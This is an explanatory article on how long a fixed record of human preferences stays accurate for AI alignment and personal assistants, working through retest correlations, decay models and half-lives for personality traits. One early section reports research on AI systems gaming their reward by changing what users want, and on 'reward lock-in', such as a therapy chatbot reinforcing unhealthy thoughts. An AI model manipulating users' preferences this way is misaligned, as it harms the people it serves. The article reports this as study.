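# How long a fixed record of human preferences stays accurate, by domain

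## What is a fixed preference target, and when is it out of date?

A preference snapshot is a record of what a person, or a group of people, wanted at one time. An AI assistant might hold answers a user typed two years ago: she likes hot curries, she hopes to become a head teacher, she supports a higher tax on fuel, and she wants the truth even when it hurts. If the assistant still uses those answers to plan her dinners, pick her news and word its criticism, and never asks again, the snapshot has become a fixed target. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that most work on AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems act as people want) treats human preferences as "fixed targets".

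How long such a target stays accurate probably depends on what it is about. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have asked the same people the same questions again after months, years and sometimes decades, so there is evidence on each of the user's four answers. But these fields use different measures, and no published study puts all the rates of change on one scale.

### How a record becomes a target

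The most thorough way to use a record of preferences is to train a model on it. People rate or compare the model's responses, and the developer adjusts the model until it favours the kind of response the raters preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known version, the developer first fits a reward model, which predicts the ratings, and then trains the AI system to score well on it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that these methods mostly assume static preferences, which they think is reasonable over short periods but false in general. They add that raters usually judge whether a response is helpful or harmless, so the dataset often reflects a standard more than anyone's personal wants.

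A written instruction is simpler. The user describes how the AI should behave, and the model reads the description before each conversation. A stored profile works in much the same way, except that software writes it based on what the user has said and done.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) built preference targets from PRISM and tested them on people who had contributed to it. PRISM is a 2023 dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated AI responses and wrote a few sentences on how an AI should behave. The researchers trained one model on everyone's pooled ratings and a second that also learned a separate set of numbers for each person, which it uses whenever that person writes. For some participants, GPT-4o condensed their background, stated preferences and past conversations into a short profile, which another model read as part of its prompt. A user can correct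 a profile or an instruction in a minute, but ratings trained into a model's weights stay there until someone retrains it.

A record can be wrong from the day it is made, before any preference has changed. *HabitusMem* (2026), a paper on the memory of AI agents, gives the example of a gift. What a user buys for a friend reveals little about the user's own taste, so a profile that lists the purchase as the user's preference is wrong.

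Many targets are fixed only because nobody updates them, but there is a reason to fix one on purpose. A system rewarded for satisfying whatever the user wants at the moment can earn more by changing what the user wants, a problem that Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The assistant in the example might do better by talking its user into cheaper dinners than by finding good curries. Conversation with an AI can change people's answers. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale, then discuss some of them with a chatbot instructed to push each rating towards the other end. Low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on average and stood at 4.7 two weeks later. High ratings fell from 7.5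 to 7.1 and then to 7.0. The study is small, and extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle by chance, though the researchers report checks that rule this explanation out. A record made before the conversation makes such a shift visible, and a system judged by that record cannot score better merely because its user has become easier to please. But a fixed record has two drawbacks: it gets older, and a system judged by it may still gain by influencing the user. Carroll and colleagues show that serving someone's initial preferences can reward a system for holding the person to them, which they call "reward lock-in". For example, a therapy chatbot might keep encouraging unhealthy thoughts that its user endorsed at the start and would otherwise have come to question.

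### Three meanings of "out of date"

A fixed record of a person's preferences can be out of date in three ways, each of which can happen without the others. The person may now answer the same question differently, the system may predict the person's choices less well than when the record was new, or the record may now lead the system to serve the person worse.

A user tells an assistant that she enjoys cycling to work, and some months later she mentions that she has broken her leg. She would still say she enjoys cycling, but a commuting plan that puts her on a bicycle is useless to her. This example comes from *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI systems notice that something in their memory no longer holds when nobody tells them so directly. It has 400 such cases and 1,200 questions about them. The best of the models tested, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1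 Pro, got 55.2% right, and models often went along with an outdated assumption when the user's question contained it. Newer models may do better. The test doesn't measure the rate at which real records go out of date, since a language model drafted the cases and human experts edited them.

A person's answer can also change without making a prediction of her behavior any worse. The user who supported the fuel tax may move from "strongly agree" to "agree" and still vote the same way. And stated priorities don't necessarily predict choices well in the first place. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) tests this link by comparing how important 1,396 PRISM participants said eight qualities of an AI's responses were with the scores they then gave to actual responses.

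Whether someone answers differently depends on how they are asked. About 22 months after the original study, Kirk and colleagues showed 530 of the participants the instructions they had written. Although 92% agreed that the text still represented their preferences, 46.8% edited it when given the chance, sometimes changing only the wording.

The same experiment comes fairly close to testing the third meaning. Participants talked to the models without knowing which was which, and they preferred the ones trained on the 2023 ratings to a generic model, so the two-year-old record was still of some use. It is unclear how much less useful it had become, because the experiment didn't include a model trained on fresh ratings.

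Most of the long-run evidence concerns the first meaning, whether people give the same answers when asked the same questions again. For personality alone, the meta-analysis *Personality Stability and Change* combines 189 estimates of stability from 178,503 people. Such data can only show how fast answers drift from the record. The record's predictions and usefulness could decay faster or more slowly, and for most domains nobody has measured them over years.

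### What a retest correlation measures

The usual statistic in these studies is the retest correlation, the correlation between the same people's answers to the same measure at two times. It is easy to misread, as an invented example shows. Five people rate from 0 to 10 how much their career and their free time matter to them, then do it again two years later.

| Person | Career, first → second rating | Free time, first → second rating |
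|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 → 3 | 3 → 5 |
| Ben | 7 → 4 | 5 → 7 |
| Chloe | 8 → 5 | 4 → 6 |
| Dev | 9 → 6 | 7 → 9 |
| Eve | 10 → 7 | 6 → 8 |
| Average | 8 → 5 | 5 → 7 |

Every rating has changed. All five people used to put career first and now put free time first, so an assistant that still used the old record would get everyone's priorities backwards. Yet the retest correlation is exactly 1 for both career and free time. Eve still rates career highest and Ana still rates it lowest, with the same gaps between people, and the correlation measures only these relative positions. Change lowers the correlation only if people change by different amounts. This condition is often left out. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, a 12-year study of values, says roughly that the more people change, the lower the correlation.

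The correlation misses mean-level change, a shift in the group's average, which here fell three points for career and rose two for free time. The correlation can also fall while the average stays the same. If Ana and Eve had swapped their career ratings, and Ben and Dev had swapped theirs, the average would have stayed at 8 while the correlation fell to −1. Real data can show a much weaker version of this pattern. Nguyen, Syed and DeYoung (2022), in *Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits*, followed a group of American students, 259 at the start, for a year and a half. They found that the averages changed little and that the students' rankings relative to one another changed a good deal more.

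For a personal assistant, the more relevant quantity is often profile stability, which is how far one person keeps the same order of priorities over time. *Stick to your role!*, a study of the values that language models express, illustrates the difference with two questions. The first is whether Jack always values tradition more than Jane does, which is about how people rank against each other and can be answered with a retest correlation. The second is whether Jack always values tradition more than benevolence, which is about the stability of his own profile. An assistant that has to choose between Ana's career and her free time needs to know how Ana ranks the two, and knowing how she compares with Eve helps little.

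*Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) reports all of these measures for 1,795 Americans who described their personalities in adolescence and again 50 years later. The average retest correlation was 0.31 after correction for measurement error. Group averages had moved by about half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people differ. Profile stability was 0.37, but part of that came from what most people's profiles have in common. For the part of a profile that sets a person apart from the average, stability was only 0.17. How much these people changed therefore depends on the measure, and the 0.17 figure is probably the most useful for judging whether a snapshot of one person still fits.

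The remaining complication is measurement error. Ana may hesitate between a 6 and a 7 and tick either, so her answer can change even if her preference has not. A measure's reliability is the share of the variance in answers (the spread between people) that does not come from such random error. Groh (2025), in *On the Unreliability of Test–Retest Reliability*, shows that when the errors on the two occasions are independent, a retest correlation is the product of the measure's reliability and the stability of the thing it measures. A questionnaire with a reliability of 0.7 then gives a retest correlation of 0.7 even if preferences have not changed at all. Errors that carry over from one occasion to the next, for instance because people remember what they ticked, raise the correlation. Because a single low correlation may reflect changed preferences or just a poor questionnaire, any estimate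 of how fast preferences change has to correct for measurement error first.

Even a high retest correlation leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one individual. Intelligence tests are among the steadier measures in psychology, but Breit, Scherrer and Preckel (2021), in *Temporal stability and change in manifest intelligence scores*, calculate that with a retest correlation of 0.80, a person's score has a margin of error of about 13 IQ points either way, on a scale with a standard deviation of 15.

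### The kinds of preference

*Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents that adapt to their users, notes that preferences evolve at different rates, so an agent's memory has to adapt quickly without losing lasting preferences. Kanwal and Tran sort preferences into immediate wants, practical goals, identities and abstract values, and describe values as relatively persistent. The long-running studies use somewhat different categories, depending on what their questionnaires covered.

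| Domain | What a snapshot might hold |
|---|---|
| Personality traits | She is orderly and plans ahead |
| Risk tolerance | She would rather have a savings account than shares |
| Values | Honesty matters more to her than success |
| Social and political attitudes | She supports a higher tax on fuel |
| Goals | She wants to become a head teacher |
| Tastes | She likes hot curries |
| Instructions to an AI | "Never soften bad news" |
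| Wishes about medical care | She would refuse a ventilator if she had no prospect of recovery |

Traits fit this list less well than the other items because they describe how a person tends to think, feel and behave, and only indirectly what the person wants. But an assistant may well act on them, and they have the longest records. The categories also overlap. The user's wish for the truth could count as a value or as an instruction, and if values and instructions go out of date at different speeds, it matters how the assistant classifies that wish.

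### One person or a population

Much of what developers train on is a snapshot of a population rather than of one person. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that in practice reinforcement learning from human feedback almost always pools ratings from many people. A pooled record can stay accurate even when the individual records are out of date, because individual changes can cancel out. If Ana and Eve swap career ratings, and so do Ben and Dev, four of the five personal records are wrong but the group average is still exactly right.

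A pooled record becomes inaccurate through mean-level change and through change in who belongs to the population. Kanwal and Tran cite research by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argued that people's core values reflect the conditions of their early years, and that a society's values shift as newer generations replace older ones. If he is right, a population snapshot can go out of date even if nobody in it has changed their mind. Retest correlations would miss this shift because they follow the same individuals.

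The importance of each kind of ageing depends on how much of a target's usefulness comes from preferences people share. In *PRISM-X*, the model with individual settings did only marginally better than the one trained on pooled ratings. If that holds more widely, a drift in what people generally like may harm a conversational assistant more than a change in who likes what. But the experiment covered only conversation, and the result seems unlikely to hold for goals or for medical wishes, where the average of other people's answers is a poor guide to what a particular patient would refuse.

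## How is a retest correlation turned into a half-life?

Half-life is a convenient measure of how long a preference snapshot lasts. It is the time until true stability, the retest correlation corrected for measurement error, falls to 0.5. To calculate it, researchers first have to separate error from real change. They then have to assume a shape for the decline in stability, because few studies run long enough to cover all of it. Either step can double the estimated half-life, or change the result from some years to a finding that stability never falls to 0.5.

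### Separating error from change

Suppose researchers ask a group of people how much their careers matter to them, ask again five years later, and find that the answers correlate at 0.60. A retest correlation is reliability multiplied by true stability, so many pairs of values could produce this result. Rudinger and Rietz (1993) make the same point with the same figure in *Und mal wieder*. If the question is perfectly reliable, true stability is 0.60, which implies a half-life of about 7 years, assuming stability falls at a constant rate. If reliability is 0.75, true stability is 0.80 and the half-life is about 16 years. If reliability is 0.60, true stability is 1 and there is no decay to measure.

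A third round of questions makes the problem solvable. The sociologist David Heise published the solution in 1969, and the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack has since applied it to decades of personality data, for instance in Replication Index's *Personality over time* (2021). Heise's idea is that change accumulates and error doesn't. People have more time to change between the first round and the third than between the first and the second, but any comparison of two rounds involves only the errors made in those two rounds. Write r12 for the correlation between rounds one and two, and s12 for the true stability between them:

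r12 = reliability × s12

r23 = reliability × s23

r13 = reliability × s12 × s23

Multiplying the first two lines and dividing by the last makes both stabilities cancel, which leaves

reliability = r12 × r23 / r13

In the career example, let the rounds be five years apart, with r12 and r23 both at 0.60 and r13, which spans ten years, at 0.48. Reliability is then 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75, and true stability over five years is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80. The annual stability, written s, is the number that gives 0.80 when multiplied by itself five times, about 0.956. The result depends heavily on r13:

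| r13, over ten years | Reliability | True stability over five years | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 7 years |
| 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 16 years |
| 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 33 years |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | none |

Raising r13 from 0.48 to 0.54 doubles the half-life, yet that difference is within the margin of error for a correlation of 0.48 in a sample of 500 people, which is about 0.07 either way. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability*, a paper on this method, confirms that its reliability estimates can vary greatly between samples, especially when true stability is low. The method can also produce impossible estimates. In an earlier Replication Index post, Schimmack applied it to a study that had questioned Americans in midlife three times, about ten years apart. The three correlations for acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a questionnaire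 states, were 0.53, 0.53 and 0.54. These imply a true stability of 1.04 over 20 years, but no correlation can exceed 1.

The method also assumes that reliability is the same in every round, that errors in different rounds are unrelated, and that people's positions in round three depend on their positions in round two, with no additional effect from round one. According to *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability*, even small departures from this last assumption can bias the estimates badly. Three rounds aren't enough to test it, because all three correlations are needed to solve for the three unknowns.

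### A constant rate of decay

Heise's method deals with one study at a time. In 1984 the psychologist James Conley fitted a single curve to 60 long-running studies of intelligence, personality and what Conley called self-opinion, mostly measures of life satisfaction. Asendorpf (1992), in *Beyond stability*, gives the formula:

C = R × s^n

C is the retest correlation, R the reliability of the measure, s the annual stability and n the number of years between the two tests. Each year removes the same proportion of whatever stability is left, as in radioactive decay, so the half-life is

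half-life = ln 0.5 / ln s

Replacing 0.5 with 0.8 in the half-life formula gives a staleness horizon, the time until true stability falls below a stated tolerance. The tolerance is a choice, and 0.8 is fairly strict. If the rate of decay is constant, the horizon at 0.8 is a little under a third of the half-life.

| Measure | Annual stability (reported) | Half-life (calculated) | Time to 0.8 (calculated) |
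|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence tests | 0.995 | 138 years | 45 years |
| Extraversion and neuroticism | 0.98 | 34 years | 11 years |
| Self-opinion | 0.93 | 10 years | 3 years |

The reported figures are those that Asendorpf attributes to Conley. Replication Index gives Conley's estimate for intelligence as 0.99, which would make the half-life 69 years and the time to 0.8 about 22 years. This half-life is half the one from Asendorpf's figure, although the two values of s differ by only half a percentage point. The half-life is so sensitive because it depends on how far s falls short of 1, and that gap is tiny for steady characteristics. If the 0.98 for personality is rounded, the unrounded value could be anywhere from 0.975 to 0.985, which gives a half-life between 27 and 46 years.

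Compounding also makes annual stability hard to judge intuitively. Replication Index reports that when Schimmack ran a Twitter poll on how stable personality is over one year, only 11% of respondents correctly chose a figure above 0.9, and 43% thought it was 0.7 at most. If annual stability were 0.7, the correlation after ten years would be 0.03, so a person's personality today would barely predict their personality a decade later.

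For neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and upset, Conley's correlations were 0.62 after 19 years and 0.33 after 45. Asendorpf shows that a reliability of 0.90 and an annual stability of 0.98 give 0.61 and 0.36, which is close, but other values fit as well or better. Dividing the 45-year correlation by the 19-year one cancels out reliability and leaves 26 years of decay. This gives an annual stability of 0.976 and a half-life of 29 years instead of 34. However, it also requires a reliability of 0.98, which is implausible for a personality questionnaire. The researchers switched questionnaires during the 45 years, which may have lowered the later correlation.

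Another problem is that Conley took R from internal consistency, which is how well the items on a questionnaire agree with one another on a single day. Someone in a bad mood may answer gloomily throughout, so the items agree and R comes out high, as if the mood were a lasting trait. If the mood has passed by the next test, the difference looks like real change, and the half-life comes out too short. In the career example, taking R to be 0.90 when it was really 0.75 would give a half-life of 8.5 years instead of about 16.

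Conley's model also assumes that change consists of many small shifts that build up at a steady pace. Asendorpf calls this "quite a bold hypothesis" about individuals, who may change a lot in some periods and little in others, but thinks it works tolerably for groups because the differences between people mostly cancel out. For a fixed target, the level at which the curve ends up matters more. In the model, any annual stability below 1 means that true stability must eventually fall to zero. At 0.98, this decline is too slow to observe in full in a human life, since 0.13 is left after 100 years. But if some part of a preference never decays, a curve that falls to zero will give the wrong half-life.

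### A curve that levels off

Anusic and Schimmack (2016), in *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being*, allow for such a part. Their Meta-Analytic Stability and Change model, or MASC, divides the reliable differences between people into a permanent share and a share that changes. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, who fitted the model to 358 measures of people's appetite for risk, write it as

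r(t) = rel × (change × (stabch^t − 1) + 1)

Here r(t) is the retest correlation after t years and rel is the reliability. The parameter change is the share of the reliable differences that comes from factors that can change, so the permanent share is 1 − change. The parameter stabch is the annual stability of those changing factors alone. When t is 0, the large bracket equals 1 and the formula gives the reliability. After many years, stabch^t is close to 0, so the bracket approaches the permanent share. If change is 1, nothing is permanent and the formula reduces to Conley's.

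Suppose the changing share (change) is 0.3 and its stability from one year to the next (stabch) is 0.7. After a year, true stability is the permanent 0.7 plus 0.7 × 0.3, which makes 0.91. It is 0.85 after two years, 0.80 after three and 0.71 after ten, and it never falls below 0.7. It therefore has no half-life, because it can fall below 0.5 only if the changing share is more than one half. Anusic and Schimmack put the changing share of personality traits at only 17%, but their estimates for life satisfaction, self-esteem and mood run from 42% to 56%. These are close enough to one half that a modest revision can change whether a half-life exists.

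It helps to have a plain sense of what a true stability of 0.8 or 0.5 amounts to. Pick two people at random and note which of them cares more about a career. If their positions follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) on both occasions, the chance that the same person is still ahead later is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the true stability and the arcsine is in radians. A true stability of 0 gives 50%, no better than tossing a coin. The next table compares the example just given with Conley's curve for personality.

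| True stability | Chance that two people keep their order | Time to reach it, constant rate (s = 0.98) | Time to reach it, MASC (change 0.3, stabch 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 86% | 5.2 years | 1.1 years |
| 0.8 | 80% | 11 years | 3.1 years |
| 0.7 | 75% | 18 years | never |
| 0.5 | 67% | 34 years | never |

The preference that follows MASC has no half-life, so by that measure it lasts longer than the preference that decays at a constant rate. But anyone who wanted to keep true stability above 0.8 would have to ask about the MASC preference again after three years, eight years sooner than the other. The MASC preference is the less stable of the two until their curves cross after about 18 years.

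The staleness horizon seems the better measure for deciding when a snapshot needs an update. By the time a preference reaches its half-life, a record of who cares more than whom is right about two pairs of people in three, compared with one in two for guessing. Most users would want to know well before then that a record was becoming inaccurate. *The Stability of Cognitive Abilities* (Breit, 2024) uses a similar measure for ability tests. It sets a minimum stability and estimates how long scores remain at least that stable. This "shelf-life" is more than five years for adults.

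The percentages in the table assume that answers follow a bell curve, and real answers may not. Asendorpf gives an example of two invented groups of six people with the same averages, spread and retest correlation of 0.49. In the first group, four people change by the same amount and two depart sharply from that pattern, while in the second everyone departs from it a little. An assistant serving the first group would hold some badly outdated records among others that still ranked people correctly, and nobody could tell this from the correlation.

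The two models can give different results even for the same data. In the MASC example with reliability set at 0.75, rounds of questions at the start, after two years and after four would give correlations of 0.635 for each two-year gap and 0.579 over the four years. A researcher who applied Heise's method to these correlations would find a reliability of 0.70 and an annual stability of 0.955, and would report a half-life of 15 years for a preference that has no half-life. The staleness horizon would come out at 4.8 years instead of 3.1. The researcher could not detect the mistake from the data, because both curves reproduce all three correlations exactly.

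Replication Index argues that the choice of model makes little difference to estimates of stability over less than ten years. That is roughly true of the correlations in this example, where true stability after four years is 0.77 on one curve and 0.83 on the other. The choice matters more for the horizon, because when a curve is falling slowly, a small error in the correlation produces a large error in the time at which the curve reaches a given value.

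### Why stability might level off

In *Patterns of Continuity*, Fraley and Roberts (2005) showed that two different curves, one falling to zero and one leveling off at about 0.55, both fit a set of published retest correlations for adult personality, which average about 0.65. They concluded that the size of a retest correlation is little guide to how lasting a characteristic is, and that researchers should look at the pattern of correlations over increasingly long intervals. They also built a model of what might produce that pattern, combining three processes that psychologists had often treated as competing explanations.

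The first process is chance. Events such as losing a job, moving to a new town or discovering a talent change people in ways that nobody could have predicted from what they were like before. The second is the influence that people and their surroundings have on each other. For example, a sociable person seeks out lively company, which keeps that person sociable. The third is an influence that stays the same throughout life, such as a person's genes.

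Fraley and Roberts simulated people under all three processes and then removed each process in turn. Without chance, nothing changed and every correlation was 1. Without the influence of people and their surroundings on each other, correlations fell much faster. Only the constant influence made the correlations level off; without it, they kept falling towards zero. If nothing holds a person in place, each chance event moves the starting point for the next one, and the original position is gradually lost. With a constant influence, events still move the person, but around a fixed central point. Because that point differs between people, part of the original ranking survives however long the interval.

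The level also depended on the baseline age used in the simulation. Correlations with age 1 settled at about 0.25 and correlations with age 10 at about 0.47, even though the strength of the three processes stayed the same. The level was higher for age 10 because people and their surroundings had come to match more closely by then.

They compared this with real data on neuroticism between the ages of 1 and 30, part of a collection of 3,218 correlations from 124 samples. After correction for unreliability, the full model's predictions differed from the observed correlations by 0.186 on average (as a root mean square, which gives large errors extra weight). The error rose to 0.250 without the constant influence, and to 0.212 without the effects of people and their surroundings on each other. This favours a curve that levels off, but only moderately, because an error of 0.186 is large on a scale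 that ends at 1, and a model with more adjustable parts will usually fit better. The data were also thin. For instance, no study in the collection had followed people from age 8 to age 30.

Fraley and Roberts point out that steady surroundings, such as the same partner and the same demands from other people, would produce the same curve as a constant influence inside the person. The part of a preference that looks permanent in a study may therefore last only as long as the marriage or job that sustains it, and a fixed record of that preference may become inaccurate afterward.

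### Telling the models apart

Two rounds of questions aren't enough to distinguish between the models. Fraley and Roberts say that at least three are necessary and that many more would be better. Chance alone could produce a correlation of 0.50 between ages 1 and 20, they note, but it couldn't explain the same correlation between ages 1 and 30 as well. If reliability is also unknown, the researcher needs short intervals to estimate it, medium ones to measure how fast the changing part decays, and long ones to see whether any correlation remains. In the example where both curves fitted three rounds perfectly, a follow-up after ten years would give a raw correlation of 0.53 if stability levels off and 0.44 if it decays at a constant rate. After 20 years the figures would be 0.53 and 0.28, a gap that almost any panel study could detect.

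Data close to this are rare, and they don't all agree. One study that Replication Index discusses tested people's personalities at the beginning and end of college and again at 40. After a correction for random error, the average correlation was 0.68 across the college years and 0.62 from the end of college to age 40. If personality at 40 depended only on personality at the end of college, and not on anything earlier, the correlation across the whole period should have been about 0.68 × 0.62 = 0.42. It was 0.55, which Schimmack takes as a sign of stable causes. That is probably right, but the correction may have left in some effects of mood on the day, which would also raise the long correlation above the product of the two short ones. To explain the whole gap, these effects would have to account for about 23% of the differences between people.

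The American midlife study makes it look unlikely that stability levels off completely within a decade. The corrected correlations for five broad personality traits averaged about 0.82 over ten years and 0.77 over 20. They should not have fallen in the second decade if stability had settled in the first, as Anusic and Schimmack's estimates for the oldest adults implied. Schimmack concluded in the Replication Index post that those estimates had put the permanent share too high. But Conley's 0.98 a year would have lowered the average to 0.67 by year 20, so the observed fall lies between the two models' predictions. Conley suggested in a comment under the post that stability looked too high in the midlife study because people had answered the same questionnaire each time.

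The most direct test of the curve's shape comes from Kuster and Orth (2013), *The long-term stability of self-esteem*, in which 3,180 people aged 14 to 102 answered the same questions six times over 29 years. Stability fell quickly at first and then more slowly, towards about 0.43, and a curve of this kind fitted better than the alternatives they tried. The pattern held for men and women and for every age group from adolescence to old age. We still can't tell from this result whether self-esteem has a half-life. If 0.43 is the level of true stability, it does, because true stability eventually falls below one half. But if the 0.43 still contains measurement error and the questionnaire's reliability is 0.8, the permanent share is 0.43/0.8, or 0.54, and true stability never falls to one half.

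## How long do personality traits and risk tolerance last?

An assistant that knows a user is cautious with money can guess that she would prefer a savings account to shares. Traits are worth storing because one entry in a profile lets the assistant infer many preferences that the user hasn't stated. Bagaïni and colleagues note that a person's appetite for risk may help to match them with suitable products, services and careers. But if the entry goes out of date, every guess that relies on it may be wrong.

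Psychologists usually describe personality by five broad traits, the Big Five: extraversion, neuroticism, openness to new experience, agreeableness and conscientiousness (being orderly and hard-working). An adult's record of these traits stays fairly accurate for several years and remains somewhat useful for decades. A record of risk tolerance probably stays accurate for a somewhat shorter time, though the estimate depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

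### Traits in adulthood

Conley's estimate of 0.98 for the annual stability of extraversion and neuroticism has held up well, if stability falls at a constant rate. Replication Index makes similar calculations for other data, some of it much older. Kelly, a psychologist who began following engaged couples in the 1930s, reported correlations for self-confidence of 0.86 over one year and 0.61 over 20. For sociability they were 0.78 and 0.45. These figures imply an annual stability of 0.98 for self-confidence, with a half-life of 38 years, and 0.97 for sociability, with a half-life of 24 years.

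*The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) combined 3,217 retest correlations from 152 long-running studies. The average correlation was 0.55 over one year, 0.49 over ten, 0.41 over 20 and 0.25 over 40. Replication Index derives an annual stability of 0.983 from these averages, which would make the half-life 40 years. This estimate is uncertain. The averages drop by about 0.008 a year throughout, so they are probably points on a fitted straight line, which can't show whether stability levels off. The calculation also implies a reliability of only 0.56, which is low for a personality questionnaire. Some of the studies were of children, who change faster than adults, and some of their change may have been counted as measurement error.

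A constant rate can also hide a quick loss in the first few years. The German Socio-Economic Panel, a large representative survey, gave people the same 15-item personality questionnaire in 2005, 2009, 2013 and 2017. *Open SOEP* (Schimmack, 2019) used the four rounds to separate the permanent share of each trait from the share that changes. The last two columns are derived from those estimates.

| Trait | Permanent share (reported) | Annual stability of the changing share (reported) | True stability after 4 years (calculated) | Time to 0.8 (calculated) |
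|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 5.6 years |
| Openness | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 5.0 years |
| Neuroticism | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 4.0 years |
| Agreeableness | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 2.4 years |
| Conscientiousness | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 2.3 years |

No trait has a half-life on these figures, because more than half of each is permanent. But every trait's stability falls to 0.8 within six years, much sooner than the 11 years that Conley's rate implies. The two shortest horizons depend on the model, since the survey collected no personality data between 2005 and 2009. They can't be far wrong, though, if true stability had fallen to about 0.75 by the first retest.

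The permanent share is uncertain. Anusic and Schimmack put it at 83% in the summary of their meta-analysis, but Schimmack's later account of the same work gives about 70%, with a changing part that keeps only 30% of its stability from one year to the next. With a permanent share of 83%, true stability never falls to 0.8. With 70% and such rapid change, it falls to 0.8 in 11 months. The staleness horizon exaggerates small differences when the permanent share is close to the chosen tolerance, and the records themselves would differ much less. After ten years, true stability would be 0.83 in one case and 0.70 in the other, so the chance that two people had kept their order would be 81% or 75%.

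The American midlife study, which surveyed people at ten-year intervals, seems at first to contradict the German panel. Using Heise's method, Schimmack estimated annual stability at above 0.99, higher than Conley's figure. Estimated true stability over 20 years was 0.83 for neuroticism and 0.92 for extraversion and conscientiousness. At a constant rate of decline, stability would take at least 24 years to fall to 0.8.

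Most of the disagreement probably comes from how far apart the questions were asked. A change that fades within a few years is gone by a ten-year retest, so Heise's method counts it as measurement error. The effect can be large. If the German panel had asked about conscientiousness only every ten years, the correlations would have been 0.65, 0.65 and 0.64, and Heise's method would have given a true stability of 0.97 over 20 years, although the German estimates put it at 0.73 after only four. A stored profile describes the person on the day it was recorded, including temporary changes, so the German horizons are the better guide for an assistant.

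Spacing doesn't explain all of the difference between the midlife study and the German panel. Even before Heise's correction, the midlife study's 20-year correlations ranged from 0.72 for neuroticism to 0.85 for extraversion, somewhat above the levels at which the German curves settle. Conley's explanation, the reuse of one questionnaire, doesn't account for this gap, because the German panel also reused its questionnaire.

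### Traits over half a century

The longest studies suggest that no more than half of a trait is permanent. If more than half were, true stability would stay above 0.5 for life. Damian and colleagues found an average stability of 0.31 over the 50 years from adolescence. In data that Conley used, the 45-year correlations were 0.33 for neuroticism and 0.26 for extraversion, or about 0.41 and 0.33 after correction for measurement error if reliability was 0.8. The "permanent" share in a 12-year study may therefore last for a decade or two and then slowly erode, as Fraley and Roberts would expect if steady surroundings help to sustain it.

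These long studies make it possible to estimate the half-life without assuming a particular curve. Over roughly 20 years, corrected correlations for adults averaged 0.62 in the study that followed students to age 40 and 0.77 in the midlife study. Over 45 to 50 years, they were between 0.31 and 0.41. True stability therefore probably falls below 0.5 somewhere between 20 and 45 years after the original record. The upper limit is less certain than the lower one because the studies had different participants and questionnaires, and the 45-year study changed its questionnaire partway through. Conley's half-life of 34 years falls within this range, although a constant rate of decline seems to fit the first few years poorly.

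### Young people and old people

A record of a child's personality goes out of date much faster than a record of an adult's. Roberts and DelVecchio compared ages by holding the interval between tests at 6.7 years. Their correlations contain measurement error, and the calculated columns below assume a reliability of 0.8 and a constant rate of decay.

| Age | Retest correlation over 6.7 years (reported) | Annual stability (calculated) | Time to 0.8 (calculated) |
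|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood | 0.31 | 0.87 | 1.6 years |
| College years | 0.54 | 0.94 | 3.8 years |
| 30 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 6.7 years |
| 50 to 70 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 19 years |

The last row depends heavily on the assumed reliability. If reliability were 0.9, the time to 0.8 for people over 50 would be less than eight years, and if it were 0.74, their ranking would not have changed at all. The assumption that reliability is equal at every age is also doubtful, since researchers have to measure young children without questionnaires.

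*Personality Stability and Change*, a meta-analysis of studies published since 2005, casts further doubt on the difference in stability between ages 30 and 60. It confirms that personality becomes more stable through childhood and adolescence, but finds little evidence of any increase after age 25. Its advantages are larger samples and questionnaires closer to the Big Five. If it is right, a profile made at 30 should last about as long as one made at 60, and an assistant would need a special rule only for its youngest users.

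Researchers have not settled whether stability falls again in old age. *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five* (Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues, 2022) reports that several studies found a fall after midlife and others did not.

Comparing intervals of different lengths can exaggerate the effect of age. For the students followed to age 40, Replication Index calculates an annual stability of 0.908 during college and 0.976 afterwards, but the college figure covers four years and the later one about 20. If stability falls quickly at first and then levels off as the interval lengthens, the annual figure will be lower over four years than over 20, even if age makes no difference. The adults in the German panel are a fairer comparison because they were also measured over four years. Their annual stability was about 0.94, which leaves a much smaller gap.

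Scores from the same students show that a constant rate of decline poorly predicts how long a young person's record stays somewhat useful. An annual stability of 0.908 implies a half-life of seven years, but their scores at the start of college still correlated at 0.55 with their scores at 40, more than 20 years later. A profile made at 18 loses accuracy quickly at first, then slowly.

Some traits also last longer than others at the same age. *Personality Stability and Change* found that narrow traits, such as the components of a Big Five trait, were less stable than broad ones. Assistants' profiles probably consist mostly of narrow entries. "Keeps a tidy calendar" is more useful for planning a week than a conscientiousness score, but it is likely to need checking sooner.

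Group averages also change, which these correlations don't measure. The same meta-analysis, using data from 242,542 people for this question, found that average traits shift towards greater maturity. Emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism, rises throughout life, and by more than earlier research had suggested. An old record of an anxious 20-year-old is therefore more likely to overstate her present anxiety than to understate it. The shift is slow, though, and Schimmack found no steady trend in any of the five traits over the German panel's 12 years.

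### Three ways to measure risk tolerance

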